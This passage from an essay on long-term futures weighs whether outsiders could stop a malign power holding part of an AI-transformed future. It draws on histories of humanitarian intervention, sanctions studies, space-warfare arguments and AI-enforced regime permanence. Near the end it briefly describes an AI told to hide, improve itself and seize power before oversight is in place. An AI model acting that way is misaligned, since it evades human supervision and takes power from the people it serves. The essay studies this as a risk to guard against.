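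Rescues that nobody attempted are harder to measure. Vietnam and Tanzania tolerated years of killing in neighbouring countries and invaded only after attacks on their own territory. The law may have restrained them until then, or they may not have cared enough about foreigners to risk a war, and both explanations predict the same behaviour. Officials may also never propose an intervention they expect to be illegal, which would leave no record of the law's influence. Four cases cannot settle how often the law prevented a rescue, particularly as all four are known for the failure of outsiders to act in time.

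The rule against intervention could have mattered most in Uganda, where African leaders believed in it and had their own reasons to want it. In Cambodia it mattered mainly after the massacres, and in Rwanda hardly at all. In North Korea's case, governments that have other reasons to protect the regime use the rule as an argument. Abolishing it would therefore probably have led to few additional rescues.

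### Wars in the name of rescue

A right to invade for humanitarian reasons would also have had victims. King Leopold II of Belgium won international acceptance of his rule over the Congo partly by promising to suppress the slave trade there. His agents then ran a forced-labour regime under which, by some estimates, as many as ten million people died. Mussolini cited slavery in Ethiopia as one of his excuses for invading it in 1935, and his forces attacked Ethiopians with poison gas. In 1938 Hitler claimed to be protecting the German minority in Czechoslovakia.

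The Charter has not ended the practice. In 2003 the American and British governments cited Saddam Hussein's crimes against Iraqis alongside their main argument about his weapons, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the years of violence that followed the invasion. In February 2022 Vladimir Putin told Russians he was sending troops into Ukraine to stop a genocide in the east. The following month the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for this claim and ordered Russia to suspend the invasion. Russia continued, and the war has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers by most estimates.

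The governments in the four case histories caused roughly 2.5 to 5 million deaths, counting North Korea's famine. The highest estimate of deaths in Leopold's Congo alone is about twice the upper figure. The comparison is crude, because Leopold acted long before the UN Charter and no rule would have saved everyone who died in Cambodia or Rwanda. But it shows that weakening the ban on invasion could cause more deaths than it prevented.

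It would be difficult to write an exception to the ban on invasion that allowed only real rescues. Vietnam and Tanzania stopped mass killers, but they would have failed a test of pure motives. Any test that relied on the invader's own word would have allowed Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Requiring approval from a body of other states blocks many false claims, but in the Security Council it also lets permanent members veto action against regimes they protect.

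## Case histories: attempts to stop atrocities inside other states

In Cambodia and Rwanda, outsiders did little to stop the killing while it was going on. In other cases, governments have tried to stop atrocities with warships, payments, courts, sanctions and bombing. The results give some idea of what neighbours could achieve against a malign holder of a share of the future.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

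Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic. Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history.

The Royal Navy was the strongest in the world, but it had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime. In 1817 a British judge ruled that no government could free Africa "by trampling on the independence of other states", according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a critical study of Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Britain therefore paid other governments for permission. In 1815 it gave Portugal £300,000 for ships the navy had seized and wrote off the rest of a loan to Portugal. In 1817 it paid Spain £400,000.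 Both governments agreed to restrict their slave trades and to let the navy search some of their ships. Spain's king spent the money on Russian warships, many of them rotten, to use against rebels in his American colonies.

These payments got governments to sign treaties against the trade, but it continued. Slavers switched flags, often to that of the United States, which refused to let its ships be searched. They shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850. The British navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post on a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. That is roughly one for every fourteen people shipped, although more than 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak.

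Force achieved more, but only against weak countries. In 1839 the British Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal signed a stricter treaty three years later. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban within months, and the trade there had almost ended by 1853. Britain treated the United States much more carefully. It backed down over searching American ships in 1841, and in 1858 it called off searches in Cuban waters because it feared the Americans would seize the island.

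*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* gives Brazil's government much of the credit for ending the slave trade. Brazil had already outlawed the trade in 1831, when the state was too weak to enforce the law. By 1850 it was strong enough, and its ministers feared that a war with Britain would ruin commerce, encourage slave revolts and leave Brazil exposed in a coming conflict with Argentina. The British navy could not have policed Brazil's ports and plantations indefinitely. If this is right, British pressure worked because Brazil's government cared more about other things than about importing slaves, which would not be true of a committed sadist or fanatic.

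### What the campaign cost and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* puts the deaths at more than 1,500, but it counts only naval personnel, while Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers, officials and expeditions inland.

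Patrols, diplomacy and courts to stop foreign slave traders were a small part of the cost, at 0.05 percent of national income. The rest was mainly lost business for British traders, shippers and sugar planters, higher sugar prices, and compensation to slave owners. (The separate items add up to 1.95 percent, so the total apparently leaves out the 0.17 percent for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps to avoid counting them twice.) By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996. Britain therefore made a large sacrifice, but mostly to end its own part in slavery rather than other countries'.

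Kaufmann and Pape explain even this sacrifice by domestic politics. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them. Many believed that God would punish England for it. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters, and the two main parties were so evenly matched that both needed their votes. In 1841 a government fell partly because it proposed to let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Kaufmann and Pape use the term "saintly logroll" for such an alliance between a moral minority and politicians who need its votes. They doubt that concern for foreigners alone is ever strong enough to make a country sacrifice so much.

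Gwee and Tan, who studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, reach a partly different conclusion. They find that support for the patrols came mainly from ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade. The two accounts are compatible, since Dissenters could have been sincere and also lucky in their political position. But support had limits. In 1846 Parliament gave consumers access to cheaper slave-grown sugar, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose. Four years later the Commons voted 232 to 154 to keep the patrols, after leading ministers had threatened to resign.

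Britain also paid its own slave owners. The abolition law of 1833 set aside £20 million, about 5 percent of a year's national output, to compensate the owners of more than 800,000 people, or about £25 per slave. The slaves received nothing. Most abolitionists objected to paying people for giving up something they had no right to own. The law also let owners keep their former slaves as unpaid "apprentices" for several years, and the owners treated them no better than before. Renewed public protest made Parliament end the apprenticeships in 1838. Britain could enforce this bargain because it ruled the colonies, whereas Spain and Portugal could take the money and let the slave trade continue.

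Critics have always suspected Britain of other motives. French and American observers thought it wanted control of the seas. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition suited British capitalism because the sugar islands were already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape answer that West Indian sugar production reached a record in 1805 and fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, sees abolition as a goal of imperial policy, and points out that Parliament did not want the Americans to get the moral credit, knowing in 1807 that Congress would probably soon end slave imports.

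The charge of colonial expansion is harder to answer. In 1851 Britain intervened in Lagos, in present-day Nigeria, to install a ruler who would cooperate against slavers. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the territory in 1861. Britain's West African bases had little value beyond suppressing the slave trade until European powers divided up the continent in the 1880s, so conquest was probably not the original aim. But the campaign gave Britain footholds in the region and a justification for expansion that others, such as Leopold II, could also use. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that abolitionism became a guiding norm for what Europeans regarded as "civilisational" action.

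### Rules that make sovereignty conditional

After the Holocaust, governments began to write down what a state may not do to its own people. The 1948 Genocide Convention commits its members to prevent and punish genocide, defined as certain acts, such as killing, intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. It does not protect political groups or social classes, so most of the Khmer Rouge's victims fell outside it. A ruler who kept his victims alive to torment them might also escape the definition, since he would not be trying to destroy the group.

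A member of the convention can take another member to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can act if the crime took place in a member state, if a citizen of a member state committed it, or if the Security Council refers the case. Neither court has a police force.

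World leaders adopted the responsibility to protect in the *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2005). Paragraph 138 gives each state the duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under paragraph 139, if states "manifestly fail" to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, other governments are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council "on a case-by-case basis".

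Being prepared to act is a weaker commitment than promising to act, and the five permanent members of the Security Council kept their veto. The international commission that proposed the doctrine in 2001 had asked them not to veto interventions to protect civilians unless their vital interests were at stake, but the summit left this out. Even the reports that preceded the summit claimed no basis for using force without the Council's approval, according to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*. The doctrine changed what governments said they owed to foreign populations, but the Council still decided whether to authorize force, as it had since 1945.

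### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces shot protesters in Libya, and the protests turned into an armed revolt. Within two weeks the UN Security Council had imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the ICC. On 17 March, as Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi and he promised to show no mercy, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Air strikes began two days later.

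Gaddafi's attack on Benghazi stopped almost as soon as the airstrikes began. But NATO kept bombing for seven months, while Qatar and some NATO members armed the rebels, until the rebels captured and killed him. The campaign cost the United States about $1.1 billion, and no NATO soldier died in combat.

In *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (2013), Alan Kuperman argues that NATO's intervention in Libya made things worse. He estimates that about 1,000 people had died and Gaddafi was close to winning when NATO intervened, and that the intervention made the war about six times longer and the death toll at least seven times higher. In Misrata, the city with the heaviest early fighting, women and children were only about 3 percent of the wounded, which suggests that Gaddafi's forces were not firing at civilians indiscriminately. Kuperman's estimate assumes that a government victory would not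 have led to a massacre, which nobody can check. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that ministers had overstated the threat to civilians and had let a limited mission turn into regime change.

Four months after the Security Council referred Libya to the ICC, the court issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, but none of them stood trial in The Hague. Libya fell into a second civil war in 2014.

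### Syria, 2011–24

Syria's government also fired on protesters in 2011, and the death toll there soon passed Libya's. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that condemned the violence and only hinted at sanctions. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. Russia went on to veto more than fifteen drafts on Syria. One of them, in 2014, would have referred the war to the ICC, and 13 of the 15 members voted for it.

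Libya may have been an excuse. Russia had a naval base in Syria and had sold arms to its government for decades, so it would probably have protected President Bashar al-Assad anyway. In 2015 it sent its air force to fight for him. Iran sent advisers and militias, while the United States, Turkey and Gulf states armed various rebels. The UN human rights office estimated that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years.

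After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, the United States prepared air strikes, and the threat led Assad to agree to give up his chemical weapons. Inspectors removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes. But Assad had not declared everything, and his air force used nerve gas again in 2017. American missiles hit one of his air bases a few days later, but the war continued.

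Western sanctions damaged Syria's economy but did not stop the killing. In December 2024 rebels overthrew Assad in less than two weeks, while his allies were occupied with other wars. Sanctions may have helped weaken his army, but their effect is hard to separate from those of corruption and exhaustion. Courts tried a few of his subordinates. In 2022 a German court sentenced a former Syrian colonel to life in prison for crimes against humanity, which Germany claims the right to try wherever they happen.

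### Myanmar and the World Court

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after insurgents attacked security posts. Soldiers killed about 10,000 people, according to evidence the ICJ later accepted (CBS News, *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*). About 1.2 million refugees now live in Bangladesh. Security Council action was unlikely because China and Russia supported Myanmar.

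The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in November 2019 over the killing of Rohingya. Its justice minister had worked at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation backed the case. In 2022 the ICJ ruled that The Gambia did not need to show that the killing had harmed it, because every member of the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). So a distant state with little military power can at least bring the perpetrator before judges.

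On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state. Myanmar had said that it was fighting insurgents. The majority answered that a military aim can exist alongside an intent to destroy a group, and that the scale and methods of the violence had no reasonable explanation without that intent. The court ordered Myanmar to pay reparations but did not set the amount. Myanmar must also let refugees return safely and report on its measures within two years.

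It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. Myanmar had already disobeyed the court's 2020 order to preserve evidence. A state that wins such a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the Council has never done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The general who commanded the army in 2017 seized power in a 2021 coup and is now president. The Arakan Army, a rebel group that also abuses the Rohingya, controls most of the region the refugees would return to. Even a willing government in Myanmar therefore could not carry out the whole order.

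### Sudan

The UN has taken more measures against atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, than in most other places. Government-backed militias began killing members of non-Arab communities there in 2003. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the region and in 2005 referred it to the ICC. A joint UN and African Union force arrived in 2008. The ICC issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009, but he visited several member states without being arrested and stayed in power until his own generals removed him in 2019. The peacekeepers' mandate ended in 2020 with the agreement of Sudan's new government.

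The militias became the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which went to war with the army, their former ally, in April 2023. The RSF besieged El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, for 18 months. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege in June 2024 but sent nobody to enforce it. That November Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians, arguing that this was a job for Sudan's government.

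The RSF took El Fasher in late October 2025. A UN fact-finding mission found that RSF fighters had killed, raped and abducted people, especially Zaghawa and Fur, and that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference", according to allAfrica's *'Hallmarks of Genocide' Found in El Fasher*. In *Sudan's RSF Militia Committed Genocide, UN Probe Finds*, Diarra (2026) attributes to the mission a figure of 6,000 dead in 72 hours. Earlier in October 2025, the ICC had convicted its first Darfur defendant, a militia leader, more than twenty years after his crimes.

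Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds 'Hallmarks of Genocide' in Darfur* (2026) calls the massacre wholly predictable and criticises the United Arab Emirates for giving the RSF military aid, which the Emirates deny. The arms embargo still covers only Darfur, so it does not ban deliveries to the rest of Sudan. Hours after the mission reported in February 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on three RSF commanders, according to TRT World's *Will the UN's genocide warning on Al Fasher trigger action*. Governments favour sanctions of this kind because they can impose them alone while giving up almost nothing themselves.

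Stronger measures did not follow. In July 2026 the UN mission opened an urgent inquiry into El Obeid, another city where it saw similar patterns emerging (Arab News, *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan's El-Obeid after finding 'hallmarks of genocide'*, 2026). Amnesty International was still calling for an international protection force that month. In September the mission asked for an arms embargo on the whole country (allAfrica, *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo*, 2026), while Sudan's government objected to being equated with the RSF.

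### The five cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Who paid | How fast | Whether the harm stopped | Whether anyone abused the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Britain, often alone | Britain | 43 years for Brazil, 60 for Cuba | Yes | Britain annexed Lagos |
| Libya | Security Council, then NATO | NATO and Arab states | About a month | In Benghazi, but the war went on | NATO went beyond its mandate to help overthrow Gaddafi |
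| Syria | Individual states, after vetoes | Mostly Syrians and neighbours who took refugees | Strikes only after chemical attacks | Not while Assad ruled | Several states pursued their own wars there |
| Myanmar | The Gambia and the ICJ | The Gambia and its backers; Bangladesh for refugees | Nine years to a judgment | No | No sign of it so far |
| Sudan since 2023 | Security Council and individual states | Neighbours who took refugees; little spent on protection | Sanctions within months, no protection force after three years | No | No rescue force to abuse; foreign suppliers fed the war |

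Only force stopped any of the killing or trading quickly, and in both cases the states that used it went beyond their original purpose. Nobody has misused the ICJ's power over Myanmar, but the court cannot make the generals obey. A body strong enough to stop a malign holder would need some safeguard against this kind of overreach, and the Security Council's approval did not provide one in Libya.

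As in Cambodia and Uganda, the perpetrator's allies mattered more than the scale of the crime. Gaddafi had quarrelled with nearly everyone, including most Arab governments, and the Council acted within a month. Assad killed far more people, but a permanent member of the Council backed him. Similarly, Britain used force against Brazil over the slave trade while tolerating the same trade under the American flag.

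### Evidence from larger samples

Five cases are too few to show how often such measures work, but political scientists have studied larger numbers of conflicts statistically. The most encouraging results are for peacekeepers. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon analysed African civil wars month by month from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 killings of civilians a month in a conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000. But the UN seldom sends peacekeepers without the government's consent, so these results may not apply where the government wants the killing to continue.

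In *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (2005), Matthew Krain compared how deadly each genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) was from year to year between 1955 and 1997. Military intervention against the perpetrators, or in support of their victims, tended to reduce the killing, while impartial intervention had no clear effect.

Reed Wood, Jacob Kathman and Stephen Gent reached a less hopeful result in a 2012 study of civil wars in general. They found that governments kill about 40 percent more civilians when outsiders intervene on the rebels' side. The two findings could both be true if threatened governments usually kill more civilians, but a government already killing everyone it can has little room to do worse. In that case, intervening is most dangerous when outsiders have overestimated how bad things are, as Kuperman thinks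 they did in Libya.

The evidence on sanctions is less encouraging. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 174 cases and rates about a third of them at least partly successful. Robert Pape examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because in most of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. Few of these cases involved atrocities. Krain's 2017 study of genocides and politicides from 1976 to 2008 found no sign that sanctions made them less deadly.

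Public criticism seems to work slightly better. In *J'accuse!* (2012), Krain found that killing tended to become less severe after human rights groups, the media and international organisations had condemned it. Perhaps perpetrators care about their reputation, or fear that something stronger will follow. All of these studies miss rulers who hold back because they expect to be punished, so sanctions and courts may prevent more killing than the studies measure.

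## Analogy: how far the record of states applies to a future divided among AI-equipped powers

A malign power with advanced AI would differ in several ways from the governments that outsiders failed to stop, and most of these differences would make it harder to rescue its victims.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the fullest argument that a fanatical power could last. The world has nearly always had several independent powers. Even after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival, North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty and their nuclear programmes. The essay considers fanaticism more likely to die out than to conquer everything, but it also takes seriously an outcome in between, in which fanatics control something like 1 percent of the reachable universe for ever. This could happen if fanatics can crush their opponents at home, if AI can keep a regime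 going indefinitely, and if other powers can't or won't step in. The essay adds that this does not justify disempowering fanatics whatever the consequences, since the attempt could start a war.

### Taking territory by force

Nuclear weapons already allow a poor state to defy a rich one. North Korea's economy produces about $30 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of what America's does. In space, distance might protect the holder of a share even if it could not threaten anyone.

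Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, whose civilisations have invented everything there is to invent. A laser beam could destroy a planet without warning, but the attacker would be aiming with information five million years out of date by the time the beam lands. A missile can correct its course, but at 90 percent of the speed of light it gives the defender up to 250,000 years of notice, and a small push is enough to make it miss. Invasion ships do worst, because they have to slow down before arriving, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years as they did. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), an extract from Millidge's essay, adds that the ships must carry their braking fuel and burn more fuel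 to accelerate it.

This especially disadvantages rescuers. Lasers and missiles can destroy a prison and everyone in it, but freeing the prisoners requires an invasion. Someone who cares above all about ending extreme suffering might settle for destroying the prison, but a cautious captor would scatter the prison's computers on unpredictable orbits to make them hard to hit.

The argument is less convincing for neighbouring stars than for neighbouring galaxies. Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and the nearest star to the Sun is only about four light-years away. At that range, an attacker's information about its target is about eight years old when the attack lands, and the defender has less than six months' warning of a missile travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light. Millidge himself warns in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that he is not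 a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics.

The analysis also assumes a defender that has spread out and prepared. Until humanity spreads out, it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and a lead in technology might make attack easier. A Forethought podcast discusses whether American dominance in space, including interceptors in orbit, could break nuclear deterrence. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests that a country might outgrow everyone else without fighting if it were the first to grab the solar system's unclaimed resources, which could give it a billion times the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. A malign state might therefore lose its share before settlement made it safe, or it might be the one that got ahead.

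### How regimes end

Political scientists have found that peaceful protest has toppled many governments, but the fanaticism essay points out that it has never toppled the most totalitarian ones. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the regimes founded in North Korea in 1948 and Iran in 1979 are still in power. So AI surveillance and robot soldiers would prevent popular uprisings, which have seldom worked against the worst rulers.

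Life extension would matter more. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines an uploaded Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

A ruler could also design his subjects. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and whoever builds them will be able to choose what the systems want. Staying in power is one of the main reasons states torture people, but a ruler whose subjects were built to be loyal wouldn't need to watch or frighten them. A ruler who only wanted power might therefore cause much less suffering than Stalin did, while a sadist or a fanatic would be as cruel as ever and far more secure.

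None of this technology has to exist when a regime takes over. MacAskill argues that a government sure of ten years in power could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim in *AGI and lock-in* that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Distance might hurt the ruler as well as help him. Nautilus' *Why colonizing the galaxy is the highest good* suggests that a unified tyranny would be hard to maintain across space, and a dictator with 1 percent of the universe would wait millions of years for news from most of his galaxies. He could get around this by sending out AI systems with fixed instructions to enforce his wishes in each colony without hearing from him.

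But if colonies are free to change, some will change for the worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that as billions of galaxies slowly drift away from their parent culture, it is statistically inevitable that some star systems will go badly wrong. Even one in a billion would be about ten trillion star systems, a negligible share of the whole but a catastrophe to anyone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering. Permanence would keep kind societies from getting worse, though it would also keep cruel ones from reforming.

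Fanatics may also lose ground before the division becomes permanent. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and a government that requires its AI to agree with its doctrine may fall behind rivals whose AI is built to be accurate. Liberal democracies now produce about three quarters of the world's output. But a dogmatic regime could steal an AI model, as the Soviet Union stole nuclear designs. Once it held territory that nobody could take, it could stay backward without losing that territory.

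### Leaving

Some victims of states can flee, as more than a million Rohingya have done. Their departure can also hurt the regime, as when scientists who fled Nazi Germany helped its enemies defeat it. The most oppressive governments respond by closing their borders, so the victims who most need to leave are already the least able to.

A holder whose AI systems did all the work would lose nothing if its human subjects left, so it might let them go or even expel them. Either would be better for them than North Korea's restrictions on leaving. Digital victims would be much worse off, because they would exist only on the holder's machines and the holder would control every connection to the outside. Even if somebody smuggled out a copy of one, the original would remain, and the holder could make as many more copies as it wanted.

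### The number of victims

The Khmer Rouge could kill no more than the roughly eight million people who lived in Cambodia, but a holder with computing power could create new victims. Suppose a digital mind needs as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts. A football pitch covered in ordinary solar panels produces about 1.4 megawatts in full sunshine, enough for 70,000 such minds, so two pitches could run more victims than the UN inquiry's highest estimate of the number of prisoners in North Korea's political prison camps. The whole output of the Sun could run about 2 × 10^25. Nobody knows how much power such a mind would need, but even if it needed a million times more than 20 watts, the Sun could run more than a billion times as many minds as there are people alive today.

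However, good holders could create happy minds on the same scale, which would leave the break-even share unchanged. A rise in s, the fraction of its share that a malign holder spends on harm, could lower it. North Korea spends around a quarter of its output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, and it also has to pay guards and feed its subjects. If defence were cheap and the regime needed no human guards, it would have much more left over for whatever it wanted, though s would stay low if it spent the surplus on luxuries such as palaces.

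### What outsiders could see

Satellite photographs and testimony from escapees exposed North Korea's camps, but they would be of little use in exposing the abuse of digital victims. Forethought's nightwatchman essay points out that, from space, a computer simulating bliss probably looks much like one running copies of an ordinary person. If so, a computer simulating torture would probably look much the same, and there would be no escapees to testify.

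News of cheating would also arrive late. In the essay's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to fill computers with bliss, which Andy values, in return for Andy running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for about two million years before finding out. Anyone who gave a distant sadist something in return for giving up cruelty would have the same problem. Handing it over in instalments would limit the loss only if they could check what they had got for each one.

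### Torres on policing space

Phil Torres, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, thinks the distances in space make law and order there impossible. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres argues that people who settle different worlds will evolve, and alter their own bodies and brains, until they are different species with different ideologies. They may be unable to understand each other, or may doubt that the others are conscious and so see no duty to protect them. Each will arm itself out of caution, and the others will take this as preparation for an attack.

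Thomas Hobbes proposed to solve this kind of distrust with a government strong enough to keep the peace. But a call for help from a planet 20 light-years away, one of our closest neighbours, takes 20 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light needs about 80 more to get there, and its first report takes another 20 to come back. The authorities on Earth would learn the result about 120 years after the crime.

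Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because with billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Defences have also tended to lag behind new weapons. Any civilisation might then attack first out of fear. Torres concludes that humanity should put off settling space, and "the longer the delay, the better" (original journal paper, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

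A reply in the same journal, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that risks of suffering belong in any discussion of the cosmic future, but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

Torres and Millidge cannot both be right about war at the same distances and level of technology. Torres relies on the history of weapons on Earth, which may be a poor guide to fighting across light-years, while Millidge's argument applies best to mature civilisations in separate galaxies. Torres could be right about the first few thousand years, when the settled worlds are close together and unequally armed. In that case a frightened neighbour might destroy a malign holder of a share, but it would be just as likely to destroy a kind one. On either view, nobody would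 arrive in time to help the victims.

### Whether governance would come first

Both arguments assume that settlers leave before anyone has authority over them. Effective control may come much earlier. Every digital mind has to run on hardware, and superintelligent AI systems may end up managing nearly all of it. Anyone who tried to simulate torture, launch a probe or secretly build a stronger AI would then be doing it on a machine that those systems could inspect. Such oversight could work with one superintelligence in charge or with several that cooperate, and perhaps even with AI somewhat short of superintelligence, as long as little hardware escaped supervision. No government has ever had that kind of oversight, so the failures of states would tell us little about it.

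A ruthless person with an unwatched AI could tell it to hide, improve itself and seize power before supervision was complete, and the more widely people share powerful AI, the more chances there are for this to happen. Several superintelligences might also stop cooperating. People cooperate partly because they need each other and like company, but an AI that can copy itself may need no partners. Even if the superintelligences did cooperate, each might do as states do and not interfere in how the others treat the people under their control. The victims of a fanatical regime with its own superintelligence would then be no better off. To protect them, supervision has to cover everyone who holds powerful AI, and whoever controls that supervision comes close to being a single ruler, who might also be malign.

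Treaties are a less drastic possibility. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty. Each would inspect the other's systems to verify this, which would require a far better understanding of AI's inner workings than anyone has now. If Assad's air force had consisted of AI systems built to obey his 2013 agreement to give up chemical weapons, those systems would have refused the order to use the weapons.

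Better verification would not have saved most past victims, though. The Security Council knew enough about Syria, but Russia vetoed action. A malign holder also has to agree to the treaty, and it has little reason to once its territory is safe. It might sign earlier, while it still fears its rivals and wants them to recognise its share.

That makes the time before settlement valuable, and there may not be much of it. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as giving the world time to get ready. The scenario's supplement on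 space includes the idea of sending an AI monitor with every probe, so that enforcers would not have to cross light-years after a violation. The nightwatchman essay, which develops this idea, says people will probably see the need for something like it before the first probes leave, but that this isn't guaranteed.

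## Proposals to deny some value systems a share

Once a malign holder has settled its territory, rescuing its victims may be impossible, so the simplest remedy is to give it no territory. Several philosophers have argued that people have no claim to get what they want if they want someone else to suffer. Deciding who these people are is harder, though Germany has made similar decisions since the 1950s, when it first banned parties that wanted to abolish its democracy.

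### The case for exclusion

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences. That aim seems to make a sadist's wish to torture someone a reason, however small, to let him do it. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), Harsanyi answered that we must completely exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, he argued, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still counted the sadist as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality.

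Harsanyi's argument is strong because it starts from the same concern for everyone's wishes that makes sharing the future attractive. It works less well against fanatics, because a man who wants sinners to burn will say that he bears them no malice and only wants justice.

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished two ways to keep nasty preferences from deciding what a society does. An input filter excludes them from the count, while an output filter counts them but rules out certain results, as constitutional rights do. He also pointed out that people filter their own preferences in public. Hardly anyone at a town meeting argues for a law by saying he hates his neighbours, because he needs reasons that other people could accept. The owner of a galaxy doesn't need anyone's agreement, so he lacks that reason to restrain himself.

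Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will let them destroy it. Popper thought it very unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force only if the intolerant refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols. His argument rests on self-defence. If star systems are as hard to capture as some expect, a torturer in a distant galaxy would pose very little threat to his neighbours, so the argument gives them little reason to deny him a share.

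John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) also considers how a society treats its own people. Rawls thought liberal societies should tolerate "decent" ones, even if they have an official religion and no competitive elections, provided that they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. He called regimes that refuse to follow such rules outlaw states. Others need not tolerate them, and may impose sanctions or, in grave cases, intervene. But Rawls identified outlaw states by what they do, so his test is hard to apply to someone who has not yet received a share of the future and has had no chance to misuse it.

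### Excluding a person, a preference or part of a share

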